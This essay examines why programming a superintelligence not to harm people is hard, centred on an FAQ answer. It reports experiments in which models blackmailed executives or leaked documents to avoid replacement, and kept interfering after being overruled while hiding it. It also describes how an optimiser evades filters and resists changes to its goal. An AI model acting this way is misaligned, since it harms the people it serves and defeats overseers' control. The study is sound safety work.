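# The Intelligence Explosion FAQ on programming a superintelligence not to harm us

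## The question and the kind of machine the FAQ has in mind

The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* is a set of short questions and answers about machines that become far more intelligent than people. Luke Muehlhauser wrote it in 2011 for the Singularity Institute, a research organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The title refers to a 1965 argument by the statistician I. J. Good that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design an improved successor, the successor could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The result would be a superintelligence, a machine far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task.

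Question 4.4 is "Can't we just program the superintelligence not to harm us?", and Muehlhauser answers "Probably not." The question is in the FAQ's section on "Friendly AI", the institute's term for AI that has a good rather than a bad effect on humanity and continues to do so after an intelligence explosion. Someone asking question 4.4 seems to want something more modest, a machine that leaves people unhurt. Muehlhauser thinks malice is a less likely danger than designers choosing a motivation that looks safe and easy to program, but that a powerful enough machine would satisfy best by diverting the resources that keep people alive.

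### Where the answer came from

By 9 March 2011 Muehlhauser had asked the readers of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, the question under the title *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?* He wrote that many people think a few such rules would solve the problem, and he mentioned Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. He had thought the rebuttal was in "The Basic AI Drives", a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro, or in one of the major articles by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, but he had skimmed them and couldn't find it. People around the institute seem to have shared the argument before anyone had written it down where a newcomer would find it, and much of question 4.4 is that written version.

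Some of the FAQ's wording comes straight from the replies. In question 4.4, Muehlhauser compares a list of forbidden actions to a cake recipe that lists only what to leave out, starting with avocados. A commenter in the thread had offered the same recipe, spelling the word "avacados". After Muehlhauser announced the finished text in a LessWrong post titled *Singularity FAQ*, a reader told him that he had misspelled "avocado", and he fixed it.

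Readers of the announcement prompted changes to the FAQ's content as well as its spelling. One reader objected to many sentences, and Muehlhauser softened several claims in response. For example, he changed "would" to "might" in the claim that an AI designed to minimise suffering would kill all humans. He also rewrote the answer to 4.4 for clarity after another reader disputed a line in it.

The FAQ bears no date of first publication, but it dates from 2011. Muehlhauser cites a *New York Times* article of 17 February 2011 in it. His plan for a longer companion, *Questions for a Friendly AI FAQ*, mentions the Singularity FAQ as already existing, and he was posting drafts of the companion by November 2011. The Computer History Museum's *Luke Muehlhauser*, a short biography from his time as the institute's executive director, also lists the FAQ under its original name. The new name avoids the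 word "singularity," which has several meanings. One reader of the announcement had complained that the "singularity" Ray Kurzweil predicts for 2045 is very different from what Yudkowsky expected by 2060.

According to a note at the foot of the FAQ, the text is up to date as of 2013, was last modified on 10 November 2015, and may not represent the current views of MIRI or Muehlhauser. It is therefore best read as a record of what the institute argued in the early 2010s.

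### A machine with a goal written into it

Muehlhauser lists three routes to a machine with general intelligence. Engineers might imitate the brain, with neural nets or evolutionary algorithms. They might try to approximate a formal model of perfect intelligence. Or they might write a seed AI, a weaker initial program that improves itself repeatedly, using the abilities it gains each time. He doesn't name a design in question 4.4, but he mentions source code that the machine can edit, which fits a seed AI best.

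This machine has a goal, in a narrower sense than the everyday one. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, give a longer version of the FAQ's reasoning and spell the sense out. They mean a utility function, which assigns a value to every state of affairs. In the standard textbook form, the machine estimates for each available plan $a$ how probable each outcome $s$ is, weights the value of the outcome by that probability, and picks the plan with the highest total:

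$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,U(s)$$

Anything people care about but leave out of $U$ adds nothing to the sum. Muehlhauser and Helm distinguish such a machine from the reinforcement learning agents of their day, programs whose only goal was to maximise an expected reward. An agent like that might seize control of its reward signal. Muehlhauser and Helm also doubt that it could become superintelligent, because it has no model of itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware.

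A specification is the exact statement of a goal or rule that the machine acts on, as opposed to what the programmers meant by it. An outer rule is a filter or prohibition, separate from the goal, that blocks some of the plans that would serve the goal.

Whether goals and outer rules really differ was a point of dispute in *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?* One commenter asked why a machine would care about a rule that tells it to maximise a number and not about another rule that tells it to stop. The most careful answer was that the goal drives the machine's search for plans, while the outer rule only restricts which of them it may select. Another commenter gave an example that makes the difference exact. Suppose a machine gets one point for every paperclip that exists, and has permission to make ten a day. Its score is simply the number of paperclips,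 $U = N$, and the limit of ten stands outside the score. An eleventh paperclip would still be worth a point. Now suppose instead that it gets one point for each paperclip it makes, up to ten points a day. If $n_d$ is the number it makes on day $d$, then

$$U = \sum_d \min(n_d, 10)$$

and the eleventh paperclip of the day is worth nothing. In English the two instructions sound nearly the same. As specifications they define machines with different reasons to act.

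Muehlhauser expects the machine to try to improve itself, reason as well as possible, keep its original goal, acquire resources and protect itself, because these aims help with almost any goal. Resources include the energy and chemical elements on which human life depends, and a machine whose goal includes no concern for people has no reason to spare them.

The expectation that the machine will protect its goal is the least intuitive of these, since people change their minds about what they want and often don't regret it. A commenter under the *Singularity FAQ* announcement gave the example of a machine that has the goal $U_1$ and a module that keeps replacing its goal with a new one, based on what people desire at the time. When the machine is about to rewrite itself, it can keep the module or drop it. If it keeps the module, a later version will have some other goal, $U_2$, and will steer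 the world towards what is best by $U_2$. If it drops the module, the later version will steer towards what is best by $U_1$. The machine drops the module because its goal is still $U_1$ when it chooses. The argument assumes that the machine can foresee the effects of its own modification and ranks futures by its present goal. If both are true, the conclusion is hard to avoid, and a mistake in the first specification would tend to persist.

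In Muehlhauser's view, a machine this intelligent need not be wise or decent enough to see that hurting people is wrong. He argues that human minds are a tiny dot in the space of possible minds, and that we have no reason to expect human motives in a machine unless it copies a human brain. Muehlhauser and Helm think the word "intelligence" misleads people, who associate it with other good traits. They cite the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall, who suggested that machines may turn out more moral than we are and offered the negative correlation between IQ and crime as partial evidence. They think this correlation may reflect human brains and societies, and has little bearing on machines. They therefore replace "superintelligence" with "machine superoptimizer", a machine that is very good at achieving its goals, whatever these are. If its goal is to maximise the number of paperclips, we cannot predict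 from its ability that it will be honest, ever decide it has made enough of them, or be persuaded by a moral argument.

### Superpower and literalness

Muehlhauser argues that the usual proposals for Friendly AI fail because any superintelligence would have two properties. The first, which he calls superpower, is an unprecedented ability to reshape the world, so the machine will reach its goals by efficient means that its designers neither foresaw nor wanted. The second is literalness, meaning that the machine acts on the mechanisms it actually has, not on its programmers' hopes. He notes that "maximize human happiness" is a short phrase and so seems simple, yet after centuries of work neither philosophy nor science has an exact account of its meaning.

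Muehlhauser and Helm dramatise both properties in a thought experiment. An unstoppably powerful genie appears and announces that it will return in fifty years. On its return you must hand it a consistent set of moral principles, which it will then enforce with great precision throughout the universe. If you have nothing ready, it will adopt the first logically coherent moral theory that anyone articulates to it. Afterwards there is no turning back, and the genie won't relent even for the sake of desires it used to have. They call it the Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly as its master tells it, with results nobody intended. (In their example, borrowed from a Terry Pratchett novel, a golem polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper.)

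If you give the genie hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that pleasure is the only good, it gathers all available resources and fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each running an endless loop of the most pleasurable experience possible. This fully satisfies the theory as stated. The genie's superpower makes the outcome possible, and its literalness keeps it from considering whether you meant something else.

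The harm requires a machine that is both very powerful and literal. Ordinary software is literal too. A payroll program with the wrong tax rate will underpay everyone until somebody notices and corrects the number. People live with literal machines because the machines are weak and their mistakes can be undone. A very powerful machine that understood what the author of an instruction meant, and acted on that understanding, would raise other worries, such as the author being a tyrant, but it would not turn a well-meant instruction into a catastrophe.

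The genie has these properties because Muehlhauser and Helm stipulate them. They call such scenarios intuition pumps, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for thought experiments meant to bring out an intuition. They concede that they cannot show that every moral theory would end as badly. For a real machine, both properties need an argument. Muehlhauser argues for superpower on the grounds that intelligence very quickly gave humans dominance over the planet, and that a machine with more of it could break into computer networks, build other machines, invent new technology and manipulate people, all faster than anyone could respond. It is plausible that more intelligence would give a machine more power, but how much of this a given machine could do is an empirical question.

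Literalness is harder to assess because Muehlhauser uses one name for two claims. The first is that a machine acts on its mechanisms and not on anybody's hopes, which is true of every machine. The second is that the machine acts only on precise specifications of rules and values, with no human common sense to fill the gaps. Muehlhauser and Helm support the second claim by pointing out that common sense is a set of psychological adaptations that humans have and an artificial mind may lack. This is a reason not to count on common sense in a machine, but it does not show that nobody could build or train a machine that has it, so whether the second claim is true depends on the machine's design.

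### What a programmer could try

Muehlhauser considers several ways to program a superintelligence not to harm us. A programmer might leave the machine's goal alone and add outer rules, such as filters that intercept harmful actions or censors that detect harmful plans. The programmer might instead make avoiding harm part of the goal, either by defining harm or by listing everything the machine must not do. Later answers cover machines that learn morality from cases people have judged, and Yudkowsky's proposal of a seed AI that works out what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster.

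Outer rules and a written-in ban on harm both require a goal that somebody can write down, or at least add rules to. But in question 4.8 of MIRI's FAQ, Muehlhauser writes that a machine made by copying a brain, or with evolutionary algorithms, neural nets or reinforcement learning, would have no "slot" for a goal such as being friendly to human interests. It would end up with some goal as it improved itself, and its makers might find that goal very hard to predict. A reader of the announcement objected that we make goals a certain way rather than predict them. Muehlhauser replied that many designs don't let us make them explicitly.

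Today's language models are of the kind he described under 4.8. They are neural nets that developers train first on large amounts of text and then to follow instructions and principles. Nobody writes a utility function into them by hand. Developers do write down how a model ought to behave, but that document shapes the model through training or as text the model reads, not as a formula for ranking outcomes. Training uses numerical scores to adjust the model, but the finished model doesn't look up a score when it acts. An argument that starts from a written goal therefore applies to language models only to the extent that training has given them something that works like such a goal.

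## Adding rules against harm on top of the machine's goals

The best-known rules against machines harming people are Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from his 1942 story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders, except where they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with either of the others. Muehlhauser begins question 4.4 of MIRI's FAQ with these laws, but says little about them except that Asimov's stories tended to illustrate why they would go wrong.

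### What goes wrong with Asimov's laws

Laws can conflict. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) retells the story "Runaround", in which a robot called Speedy is ordered to fetch fuel on Mercury but senses danger at the fuel pool. It runs in circles because the Second Law drives it toward the pool while the Third drives it away. It recovers only when a man walks into the same danger and the First Law overrides the others. Muehlhauser and Helm point out that even a single rule can produce a conflict, since every available action, including doing nothing, may harm somebody.

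Laws also leave gaps. In Asimov's "Little Lost Robot", some robots have a shortened First Law that omits the part about inaction. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin worries that such a robot could put a person in danger, knowing it could prevent the harm, and then let the harm happen without breaking the shortened law at either step.

The words "human" and "harm" also have no definition. Singer (2009), in *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, describes an Asimov story in which robots recognise only one group of people as human and commit genocide while following the laws. Sawyer (2007), in *Robot Ethics*, recalls Jack Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands", in which robots that must guard men from harm create a totalitarian society. Sermanet and colleagues point out that a robot that takes the First Law strictly may refuse to perform life-saving surgery because surgery injures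 the patient.

On the laws, the FAQ cites *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics* (2008), a paper by the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson that starts from a later Asimov story, "The Bicentennial Man". She concludes that the laws are an unsatisfactory basis for machine ethics whatever the moral status of the machine. Moral status is relevant because the Third Law ranks below the Second, so a robot would have to obey a person who told it to destroy itself.

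Singer quotes a more practical objection from the roboticist Daniel Wilson, who asked how anyone was supposed to program laws written in English. This was a good objection in 2009, but it is much weaker now because language models can take rules in English.

A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?* pointed out that the First Law in Asimov's stories is less a failsafe than the drive the robot acts on. A filter that can only cancel actions could not have sent the robot Speedy to rescue a man. Asimov's robots go wrong because of what their laws require, not because they try to get rid of the laws, so the stories don't illustrate the FAQ's argument against rules added on top of a machine's goals.

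### Why a filter becomes an obstacle

Muehlhauser's argument concerns filters and censors added to a machine that has some other goal. A filter blocks some plans but doesn't change how the machine ranks them, so a forbidden plan can still rank highest. Any plan that achieved the same result without setting off the filter would rank above the other plans the filter permits. A machine that searches for high-ranking plans will therefore look for ways around the filter, as it would with any other obstacle.

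The designers can add another rule to protect the first, but the same reasoning applies to it. The scheme works only if they anticipate everything the machine could think of, and a superintelligence is by definition much better at thinking of things than they are. Muehlhauser concludes that such constraints are nearly certain to fail, however elaborate.

A commenter in the thread added that a seed AI has a reason to keep its goal when it rewrites itself, but no comparable reason to keep a filter. Even if some of the filter's code survived one rewrite by accident, it probably wouldn't survive many.

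### A limit and a penalty

With $U$ again for the machine's goal and $a$ for a plan, an outer rule keeps some quantity $C$ below a ceiling $c$:

$$\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[U \mid a] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(a) \le c$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[U \mid a]$ is short for the probability-weighted sum in the earlier formula. The alternative is to subtract a penalty for harm $H$ from the goal, with a weight $\lambda$ for how much each unit of harm counts:

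$$\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[U \mid a] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[H \mid a]$$

If $C$ and expected harm are the same quantity, then in many well-behaved problems the penalty and the limit select the same plan for some value of $\lambda$. They differ once the machine can affect the rule itself. A machine with the penalty has a reason to keep it, because its present goal gives a low score to a future in which the penalty is gone and people get hurt. If the machine has the limit instead, $U$ does not score a future lower for lacking that limit.

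Even with the penalty, the machine will choose a harmful plan if the gain in $U$ is larger than $\lambda$ times the harm. One commenter proposed weighting the safeguard far more heavily than paperclip production, and accepting that the machine would make fewer paperclips. That seems sensible, but the weight has to be large enough for the penalty to exceed the biggest gain the machine will ever come across.

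The thread's two paperclip machines show how much can depend on where the limit is. Over a year, the machine with the limit outside its score earns 3,650 points if it keeps to ten paperclips a day. Suppose a plan has a 1% chance of lifting the limit and making a million paperclips, and a 99% chance that the owners switch the machine off before it makes any. The plan is worth 10,000 points on average, so the machine prefers it.

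The other machine gains nothing by lifting the limit, because the limit is built into its score. The same gamble gives it at best a 1% chance of the 3,650 points it could have had anyway, or 36.5 points on average. It therefore keeps to ten a day without anyone enforcing the limit.

This doesn't make the capped machine safe. The commenter who proposed it thought it would probably wipe out all life anyway, so that nothing could ever interfere with its production. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of reading-group notes on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, poses the same difficulty as an open research question: how do you ask for ten paperclips without asking for the universe to be devoted to making success slightly more certain? If the machine can raise its chance of earning the full 3,650 points from 99.9% to 99.99%, its expected score rises by a little over three points, which is enough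 reason to do so unless something else in its goal counts against the resources used. Another commenter argued for putting a limit on time and energy into the goal. That would help, but someone replied that the machine would then need another limit on what it uses to check how close it is to the first, and so on without end.

### Which line of code is the real goal?

The thread also included a sharper version of the doubt about whether goals and rules really differ: why shouldn't "maximise paperclips" be the obstacle and "try not to murder everyone" the machine's goal?

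One reply was that asking what the machine *really* values is anthropomorphic, because what matters is what the program does with a line of code, not how the line is labeled. A commenter compared two businessmen in a country that takes half of everyone's earnings in tax. One wants to make money and pays the tax because he has to, so his search for profit includes looking for tax shelters. The other wants to make money but also likes paying tax because it helps his country, so he doesn't look for shelters.

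This answers the objection for a filter applied after planning. Such a filter is likely to fail even if the machine knows nothing about it. Suppose the ten thousand highest-ranked plans are all harmful, and the filter misses one harmful plan in a thousand. If its errors are independent, the chance that it catches all ten thousand is about 1 in 22,000. A planner that keeps submitting its next-best plan will almost certainly get a harmful one through. The filter has to be more accurate as the planner gets better at finding plans that score well.

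The argument is weaker against a limit inside the choice procedure. Suppose the procedure considers only plans whose predicted consequences stay within the limit, and counts the actions of any successor among those consequences. A plan to remove the limit and then exceed it would itself exceed the limit, so the machine couldn't choose it. One commenter made roughly this point in the thread, arguing that the FAQ's reasoning holds for a particular kind of utility-maximiser and a particular kind of safeguard. The commenter suggested that designers could instead forbid certain options as means to an end, or make the machine ask people about any plan with a suspiciously high value. *Chaining the evil genie*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that such constraints needn't severely impair the machine. Taking over the world involves steps that making paperclips doesn't, such as disabling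 the military, so designers can restrict those steps.

I don't think this solves the problem with outer rules, and it isn't quite meant to. Such a limit works only if it covers everything that matters, including indirect effects, and the machine predicts those effects correctly. The designers no longer have to defeat the machine's own planning, but they still have to specify precisely what the machine must not cause.

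### Whether a leaky rule is worth having

Muehlhauser asks whether constraints would keep a superintelligence from harming us. A commenter in the failsafe thread thought the better question was how much a given safeguard changes the probability of disaster. If the machine's goal has a 20% chance of being disastrous, and a rule has a 30% chance of holding when it is, the rule cuts the risk to 14%. But another commenter guessed that failsafes mostly create a false sense of security, which can outweigh the benefit. If the designers relax because of the rule and launch a machine whose goal has a 30% chance of being disastrous, the risk is 21%, slightly higher than with no rule.

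The FAQ in effect claims that, for a superintelligence, the 30% chance of the rule holding is really close to zero. For weaker machines, the chance may be much higher. The most balanced view in the thread was that failsafes are necessary and desirable but not sufficient. One commenter extended the FAQ's cake analogy, arguing that even a complete recipe is safer with a line about what to do if the cake catches fire.

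Another participant wanted to keep the outer rules and add many more. This participant argued that three or four laws were clearly too few but a few hundred thousand might work, so every machine should check its plans against a large, constantly updated body of law before acting. Others answered that human lawyers find loopholes all the time, and that negligence laws depend on what a reasonable person would expect, a standard that is hard to apply to a machine that foresees far more than any person.

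### Robot constitutions

In 2025 Google DeepMind tested something similar on a smaller scale. Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark, a collection of scenes and instructions based on images from homes and offices, hospital injury reports and science fiction. They asked a model whether an instruction was undesirable. If the model's prompt included a "constitution", a list of rules in English, they asked instead whether the instruction violated it. They compared the answers with human judgements. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro with 339 constitutions, some written by people and others generated by models. In an "amending" step, a model looked for cases that broke a rule and rewrote the rule to handle them.

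They also ran an adversarial version in which the prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still follow its constitution strictly. The percentages below measure agreement with human judgements.

| Rules given to the model | Normal | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% |
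| 32 generated rules, amended five times | 86.7% | 74.6% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

Under normal conditions the rules added little, and the 32 unamended rules did worse than no rules. This comparison is not quite fair to the model without rules, which had to answer a vaguer question. The rules mattered much more when the prompt had reversed the model's judgement. Longer and more specific constitutions tended to do better there, which somewhat supports the commenter who wanted more laws. A specific rule, such as one against leaving a fenced area, doesn't require the model to judge what is good. Amending Asimov's laws made them worse, perhaps because a nuance such as "minimise harm", which permits the surgery, also leaves more to the model's judgement. Although the best constitution ran to almost 300,000 characters, Sermanet and colleagues say that no constitution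 is perfect and that interpreting rules takes common sense. In a live demonstration, for example, their system objected to cutting a banana because the banana was fragile.

One of their experiments is close to the FAQ's filter. They took seven dangerous driving commands from earlier work in which researchers had manipulated the model controlling a robot, and asked a separate model to check them. With no constitution and no special prompting, it judged five of the seven correctly. Several set-ups caught all seven, including one that had no constitution but used step-by-step reasoning and a reminder that the situation was real. This is encouraging for using a second model to check the first. But the seven commands were fixed in advance, so the experiment didn't test the situation Muehlhauser worries about, in which something searches for a command that this particular checker would miss.

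Models are also better at recognising danger than at staying within a stated limit. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave models a robot's physical limits, such as being unable to lift more than 20 kg, and asked them to point at objects in a picture that the robot could safely handle. Across 164 pairs of pictures and limits, models broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Yet the three leading models in the study averaged 92.3% at identifying the most likely injury in a written scenario. The models seem to have broken limits because they misjudged objects and grippers, not because they were trying to evade a rule. More reasoning time and training on examples of reasoning about such limits both reduced these failures. The models date from 2025, and Google DeepMind has since released newer ones for robots, such as *Gemini Robotics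 ER 2* (2026).

### Telling a model not to harm people

Unlike these tests, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, gave the model a goal that competed with the rules. Language models played an email agent at a fictional company, with instructions to serve American interests. The company's emails showed that management was abandoning that aim and would replace the model the same day. In one scenario, the emails also showed that the executive responsible was having an affair, which the model could use for blackmail. In another, the model could leak confidential documents to a competitor.

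Anthropic then added three plain prohibitions to the instructions of one model, Claude Opus 4. The rules told it not to jeopardise human safety, not to spread personal affairs or use them as leverage, and not to disclose confidential information outside the company. Across 100 runs per condition, the rules reduced blackmail from 96% to 37% and leaking from 96% to 75%, so the model still often did what they forbade.

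Is this Muehlhauser's obstacle? Only in part. The prohibitions were sentences in the same prompt as the goal, with no mechanism to enforce them, so the model had nothing to remove or circumvent. Its behaviour looks more like the penalty formula with too small a $\lambda$. In the main experiments, models from several companies wrote in their reasoning that an action was unethical or broke confidentiality, and then that the goal outweighed this. (What a model writes there may not reflect how it actually reached its decision.)

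Changing the goal seems to have worked better than adding prohibitions. In a version of the leaking scenario without the threat of replacement, Claude Opus 4 leaked documents in 57% of runs when its goal was to serve American interests, and in 2% when its goal was to put ethical principles first. The conditions differ too much to compare these figures directly with the 75%, but the direction of the difference is what one would expect from the FAQ.

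The scenarios were also extremely contrived. Anthropic repeatedly revised the prompts to make harmful behaviour more likely, and closed off the harmless options. When it removed both the threat and the conflict of goals, no model blackmailed anyone, and there was only one leak.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, note that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail scenarios with newer models. They looked for other failures in simulations with more recent models, and found some. In one simulation, an AI company had overruled the model's objections to an experiment and told it that the decision was final. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered anyway in 19 of 20 runs, and hid the interference in 11 of them. Most of the other models interfered at least sometimes, but nearly always told the team. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking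 models by these rates, because they had adapted the scenario to some models more than to others.

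## Writing "avoid harm" into the goal itself

Muehlhauser's alternative to outer rules is to build the constraint into the goal, so the machine has no reason to remove it. But MIRI's Intelligence Explosion FAQ says someone then has to specify "harm", and it is very hard to do so in a way that doesn't end badly when a superintelligence acts on it.

### Pain, desires and a list of don'ts

If harm is defined as pain, the machine can avoid causing harm by rewiring people so that they don't feel any. This would leave them worse off, since pain warns of injury. People born without it often hurt themselves badly and don't notice. Asking for happiness instead doesn't help much. Muehlhauser suggests that it might be easier for a machine to alter our brains so that we are happiest sitting quietly in jars than to maintain a world that suits the brains we have.

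If harm means thwarting people's desires, the machine can avoid harm by changing those desires. A reader of the *Singularity FAQ* announcement objected that people also desire to keep the desires they have. Muehlhauser answered that this wish could not stop a machine with a completed neuroscience. The reader replied, correctly, that the machine would still be breaking its own constraint, whether or not we could defend ourselves. The FAQ's one-sentence example doesn't specify whose desires count, or at what time.

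Another commenter considered which desires the machine should use. If it judges each possible future by the desires of the people living in it, it can do well by giving them desires that are easy to satisfy. Your present wish to be left alone would count for nothing, because you wouldn't mind after the change. If the machine records everybody's desires on the day it is switched on and uses that record forever, later changes of mind won't count. It could instead use whatever people want at the moment of each decision, but a machine that can rewrite itself would stop updating, for the same reason that it protects any other goal, and would end up with the fixed record.

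The reader was still unsatisfied because a fixed record would include the desire to be able to change one's mind. The commenter replied that the machine would then look for a way of changing people's minds that they don't object to, such as holding extraordinarily persuasive conversations or arranging which philosophers they meet. Defining harm therefore requires defining manipulation. Counting every large change in a person as harm wouldn't work because, as *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out, people change without anyone manipulating them, often for the better.

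The FAQ's remaining candidate avoids the word "harm" and lists the actions the machine must not take. Muehlhauser's comparison with a cake recipe is meant to show why this fails. An ordinary recipe specifies one cake, while a list of prohibitions allows everything its writers failed to think of, nearly all of which would not produce a cake. The machine can cause harm without breaking any rule on the list, because it takes the best plan the rules still allow.

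### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky's 2007 post *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which the FAQ cites, gives a fuller version of this argument. He asks you to imagine that your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and that you are in a wheelchair and can't go in. You have an Outcome Pump, a device with a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. It doesn't understand English, so you pick out your mother with a photograph and set the chance of a reset to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button and strongly disfavours futures in which you press it, but a burning beam flattens you before you can reach it.

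The pump has no mind and no malice, and its behaviour is a matter of arithmetic. In Yudkowsky's example, if heads brings a 99% chance of a reset and tails a 1% chance, a fair coin comes up tails with odds of 99 to 1. In general, if a future $f$ has probability $p(f)$ without the pump and a chance $q(f)$ of escaping a reset, its final probability is

$$P(f) = \frac{p(f)\,q(f)}{\sum_g p(g)\,q(g)}$$

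Yudkowsky gives no numbers for the fire, but some invented ones show what goes wrong. Suppose the chance of no reset is one in a million if your mother stays inside, one in a thousand if she ends up just outside, and 1 if she ends up far away. The columns of figures below give the chances without the pump, then under this wish, then under the same wish with explosions forbidden, and last under a milder wish that equally accepts every future in which she is outside.

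| What happens to her | No pump | As far as possible | Explosion forbidden | Anywhere outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays inside | 96.9% | 0.1% | 3.1% | under 0.01% |
| Somebody carries her out | 1.0% | 1.0% | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| Falls from a window | 2.0% | 1.9% | 64.6% | 64.5% |
| Explosion throws her far | 0.1% | 97.0% | 0% | 3.2% |

If you forbid the explosion, the fall becomes the most likely outcome. In Yudkowsky's story, too, the mother falls from a second-story window after the patch and breaks her neck. You could forbid that as well, but Yudkowsky argues that each patch brings the wish closer to being a giant table of your judgments on every possible course of events.

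The specification is wrong because it measures distance when you care about your mother's life. The optimisation is also very strong. The pump favours a distant future over a nearby one by a thousand to one, which is enough to make a freak accident nearly certain. The milder wish has the same wrong specification, but it doesn't favour greater distances once she is outside, so an explosion is no more likely than usual relative to the other ways of getting out. However, falling is also a more common way out than rescue. If firefighters had been on their way and she had started with a 20% chance of being carried out, the mild wish would have saved her about 90% of the time, while the distance wish would still have blown up the building about 82% of the time.

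Strong optimisation does no damage if the specification is right. If a pump never resets a future in which someone carries her out safely, and resets all but one in a million of the rest, it rescues her more than 99.99% of the time. If the specification is wrong, the damage depends on how strongly the machine optimises and on whether the ordinary ways of satisfying the wish are good.

Yudkowsky's conclusion is more sweeping. He argues that no wish is safe if it is smaller than "an entire human morality". You value your mother's health and peace of mind as well as her life, and you would accept the death of the family dog to save her but would rather avoid it. Which of these values will matter depends on the route the pump takes, so you can't tell in advance. The claim is about how much a goal has to contain, and Yudkowsky has since denied that the post was about what a machine could understand.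 The claim seems roughly right for a device that pushes as hard as it does under the distance wish, but it is too strong for the mild wish, because a wish that somebody would probably have fulfilled anyway, in an acceptable way, needs much less detail.

People tend to overlook bad ways to reach a goal because they never consider plans they would find repugnant. Yudkowsky gives the example of biologists who thought that selecting groups for small population size would make animals restrain their breeding, but in the laboratory this selection produced cannibalism.

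### How wrong can a goal be?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom calls this kind of failure perverse instantiation, meaning that the machine satisfies a stated goal in a way that defeats its designers' intention. One of his examples is the goal "make us smile", which a machine could achieve by paralysing our facial muscles into permanent smiles. If the designers forbid it to interfere with the muscles, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them.

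Yudkowsky had used smiles in a 2008 post, "Magical Categories", to criticise a proposal by Bill Hibbard. Hibbard wanted machines to learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then to have it as their goal. Yudkowsky answered that such a machine might fill space with microscopic smiling faces. "Happiness" looks like a simple category because people unconsciously use their own values to decide what belongs in it.

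In the 2009 post "Value is Fragile", Yudkowsky goes further, arguing that a future can lose nearly all its worth if the goal behind it omits a single thing people value. For instance, a machine whose goal left out boredom might replay one excellent experience forever, and one that placed no value on consciousness might fill the universe with discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy.

Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, gives the closest thing to a formal argument for this. A slightly wrong goal may agree well with the right one in the situations people normally meet. A powerful optimiser searches a far larger space, where the agreement can break down, and then a top score on the wrong goal is no evidence of a high score on the right one. In the burning building example, being further from the fire usually makes you safer, but this stops being true when somebody looks for the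 greatest distance physically possible.

Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is airtight, because it needs an explanation of when and why the agreement breaks down. It may also prove too much. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with endless repeated bliss or life in an experience machine, and people's values differ in countless smaller ways. If every small difference were fatal under strong optimisation, almost no human could be trusted with such power either. Carlsmith thinks many people would do far better than a paperclip maximiser, which suggests that some errors in a goal are survivable.

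The fragility argument also doesn't fully fit question 4.4, because it is about a machine that shapes the entire future according to its goal. Somebody who asks for a machine that won't harm us may be happy for people to keep shaping the future themselves, and a machine that lets them do so doesn't need a theory of boredom.

### Asking for less

The Effective Altruism Forum post that proposed restricting the steps towards a takeover also defends modest goals of this kind. In the usual debate, a newcomer suggests a goal, somebody finds a catastrophic loophole, the newcomer adds a constraint, and this repeats until the newcomer gives up. The post argues that this proves less than people think, because the process may be more like debugging than a hopeless game. The first goal might lead to a takeover with 99% probability, the second with 90% and the third with 80%.

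The final goal is to build at most a million paperclips, for under $10,000, within a year, without directly or indirectly causing anyone's death or shortening the lives of any group of people by more than ten years. Each limit has loopholes on its own, but the other limits help close them. A machine that hides for decades to gather strength misses the deadline. Self-replicating machines that keep running after the deadline would eventually kill somebody. Even a plan to keep everybody alive in jars would require billions of operations without killing anyone, either in surgery or while they run away. The definition of death can be imperfect as long as it covers most deaths.

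This is a serious reply, because it reduces the machine's incentive to exploit flaws in the specification as well as improving the specification itself. But as with the paperclip quota, a cap still leaves the machine some reason to make its success more certain, and the deadline and the ban on deaths have to outweigh that. The post relies on early machines being too weak to find a plan that gets around all the limits, whereas the FAQ assumes a superintelligence. Tight limits on time and scope also rule out much of the long-term planning that people would want a superintelligence for. The post also does not settle how to program the limits as intended. If the deadline depends on a computer's clock, for example, the machine might alter the clock.

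Much also depends on how "directly or indirectly causing" is interpreted. Over a year, a factory's deliveries will slightly change who is on which road and when, and therefore who dies in traffic. A ban on causing any death could forbid almost everything unless there is a way to tell which deaths count.

### Harm compared with what?

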